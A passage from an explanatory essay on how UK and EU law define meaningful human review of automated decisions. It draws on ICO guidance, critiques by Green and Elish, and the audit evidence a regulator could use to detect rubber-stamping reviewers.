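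These requirements are not yet in force. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026, the National Law Review reported. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so a points system like Poland's would probably fall outside it, although Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to any automated processing of personal data.

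### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. Ministers can specify, with Parliament's approval, which cases do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement.

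The Act also makes it easier for organisations to automate decisions. It prohibits automated decisions mainly where they rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, with some exceptions. In most other cases, an organisation may automate a significant decision if it tells the person about it and lets them comment, contest it and have a human intervene. Erskine-Fox describes this in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The provisions apply only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026.

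Parliament set a different test for the intelligence services in the same section of the Act. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has the opportunity to approve, refuse or affect them. An analyst who accepted every recommendation unread would have had that opportunity, so the decisions would not count as entirely automated. Under the general test, the same behaviour would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

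The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explains the general test in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), the person involved should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
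- take the relevant data and factors into account.

The first and last points describe what the reviewer does, while the other three describe what she can do. She has to meet the criteria for every decision. Checking a sample is not enough, because the rest would have no human involvement. Someone who only enters data for the system does not count as involved. The organisation should keep a record of the human's part. The list includes no minimum review time and does not cover whether rejecting advice takes more effort than accepting it.

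By these criteria, a Polish counsellor who accepted a profile without considering it might count as someone who had merely entered the data, even though counsellors had the authority to change profiles and often shaped them through the answers they chose.

The UK's ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Many described their tools as decision support, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, but the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many were likely to be making solely automated decisions. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding suggests that some employers misjudge their own tools but does not show how common this is.

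ICO's *Key findings how are employers automating their recruitment processes* reports that the conflict between efficiency and human involvement was most noticeable when employers rejected candidates. In a hypothetical case, a tool ranks 2,000 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 100. She has considered everyone she invites, but the employer rejects the other 1,900 without anyone considering them. Spending five minutes on each would take her 158 hours, or about 20 working days, and remove most of the tool's benefit. The employer could instead admit that the rejections are automated and provide the safeguards for automated decisions.

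The law gives employers some reason not to admit that software is making their decisions. Under the Act, a candidate has a right to human intervention if software openly rejects them, but not if the rejection follows a brief but sufficient review by a person. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, notes that other rules may still require review and transparency in such cases. It is also hard for the candidate to find out whether the review was sufficient.

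The ICO's guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). It will inform a separate statutory code that the regulator is to develop, and courts will have to take that code into account.

### Green's and Elish's objections

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that better definitions of human review would not be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, since they often miss an algorithm's mistakes and override it in the wrong cases. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools. An agency can introduce a tool that it could not defend as an automatic decision-maker if a person signs the result. The signature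 reassures the public, and the agency never has to show that the tool is good enough for the job.

Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it, produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

In a 2019 article, Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, introduced the term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, even though that person had little control. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected when the speed sensors iced over, leaving the pilots with a confusing situation and little time. Much of the public discussion then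 focused on their errors.

A caseworker with 80 cases a day could be in the same position. Her employer sets her caseload, but she is held responsible for the cases that go wrong. The Polish counsellors seem to have understood this, since they worried about being held responsible for the profiles they changed.

The best evidence against Green's first argument comes from Allegheny County, where hotline staff compensated for many scores that a software fault had set too low. But the case also supports him, because nobody repaired the software for more than a year.

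His proposal also has drawbacks. A small job centre cannot run a randomised trial, and a large agency may commission a study as a formality. Evidence also goes out of date, as the 95% figure for VioGén has. Still, the trials in Colorado and at Penda Health show that such tests are feasible, and agencies that plan to use a tool on hundreds of thousands of people could afford something similar.

Under Elish's argument, the person nearest the machine can still be at fault. According to del Pozo Pérez, the Spanish court in the 2020 ruling held the Interior Ministry liable even though officers had lowered the algorithm's rating themselves. Responsibility could be divided using the strict definition of over-reliance, with a worker answering for errors that she had the time, information and authority to find, and her employer answering for the rest.

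### Evidence a regulator could demand

A regulator can divide responsibility in this way, or apply the SCHUFA or British test, only if it knows what happened in individual cases. The ICO was already moving in this direction in 2019. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the ICO's view that organisations should identify reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The second condition matters because frequent agreement alone does not prove deference.

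| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case and caseload | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the file | Whether a longer review involved any thought |
| Overrides by each reviewer, in each direction | Reviewers who never depart from the advice, or who can change it only one way | Whether the overrides were right |
| Judgements recorded before the advice appears | How often people change their answer to match the tool | Whether they were right to change it |
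| Audits of accepted advice | Errors that nobody noticed or appealed | How reviewers would handle a new kind of error |
| Planted errors | How often reviewers follow wrong advice | Whether they miss as many real errors |

Staffing figures are the easiest place to start. If an office makes 300 decisions a day and a proper review takes ten minutes, it needs 50 hours of reviewers' time a day. Three reviewers working eight-hour days have at most 24 hours, so they cannot be reviewing every case properly, even if the office's procedures require it.

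Audits of accepted advice cost more but come closest to measuring over-reliance. Suppose an organisation accepted the tool's advice in 9,500 of 10,000 decisions. Independent experts re-examine 400 of the accepted cases, chosen at random, and find the advice wrong in 20. In 12 of these, the evidence against the advice was in the file and the reviewer had time to read it. In the other eight, the reviewer lacked either the evidence or the time. At the same rates, about 475 of the 9,500 accepted recommendations were wrong, and about 285 of those, give or take 160, were cases of over-reliance. Better reviewing could have prevented these, but preventing the other 190 or so would have required a better tool, better information or more time.

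A regulator should be careful about turning any of these measures into a target. If it required reviewers to override at least 5% of recommendations, some would pick cases to override at random, as Carla did, and make the decisions worse. A minimum time per case would be less likely to lead to bad decisions, but a reviewer could meet it by leaving the file open on her screen.
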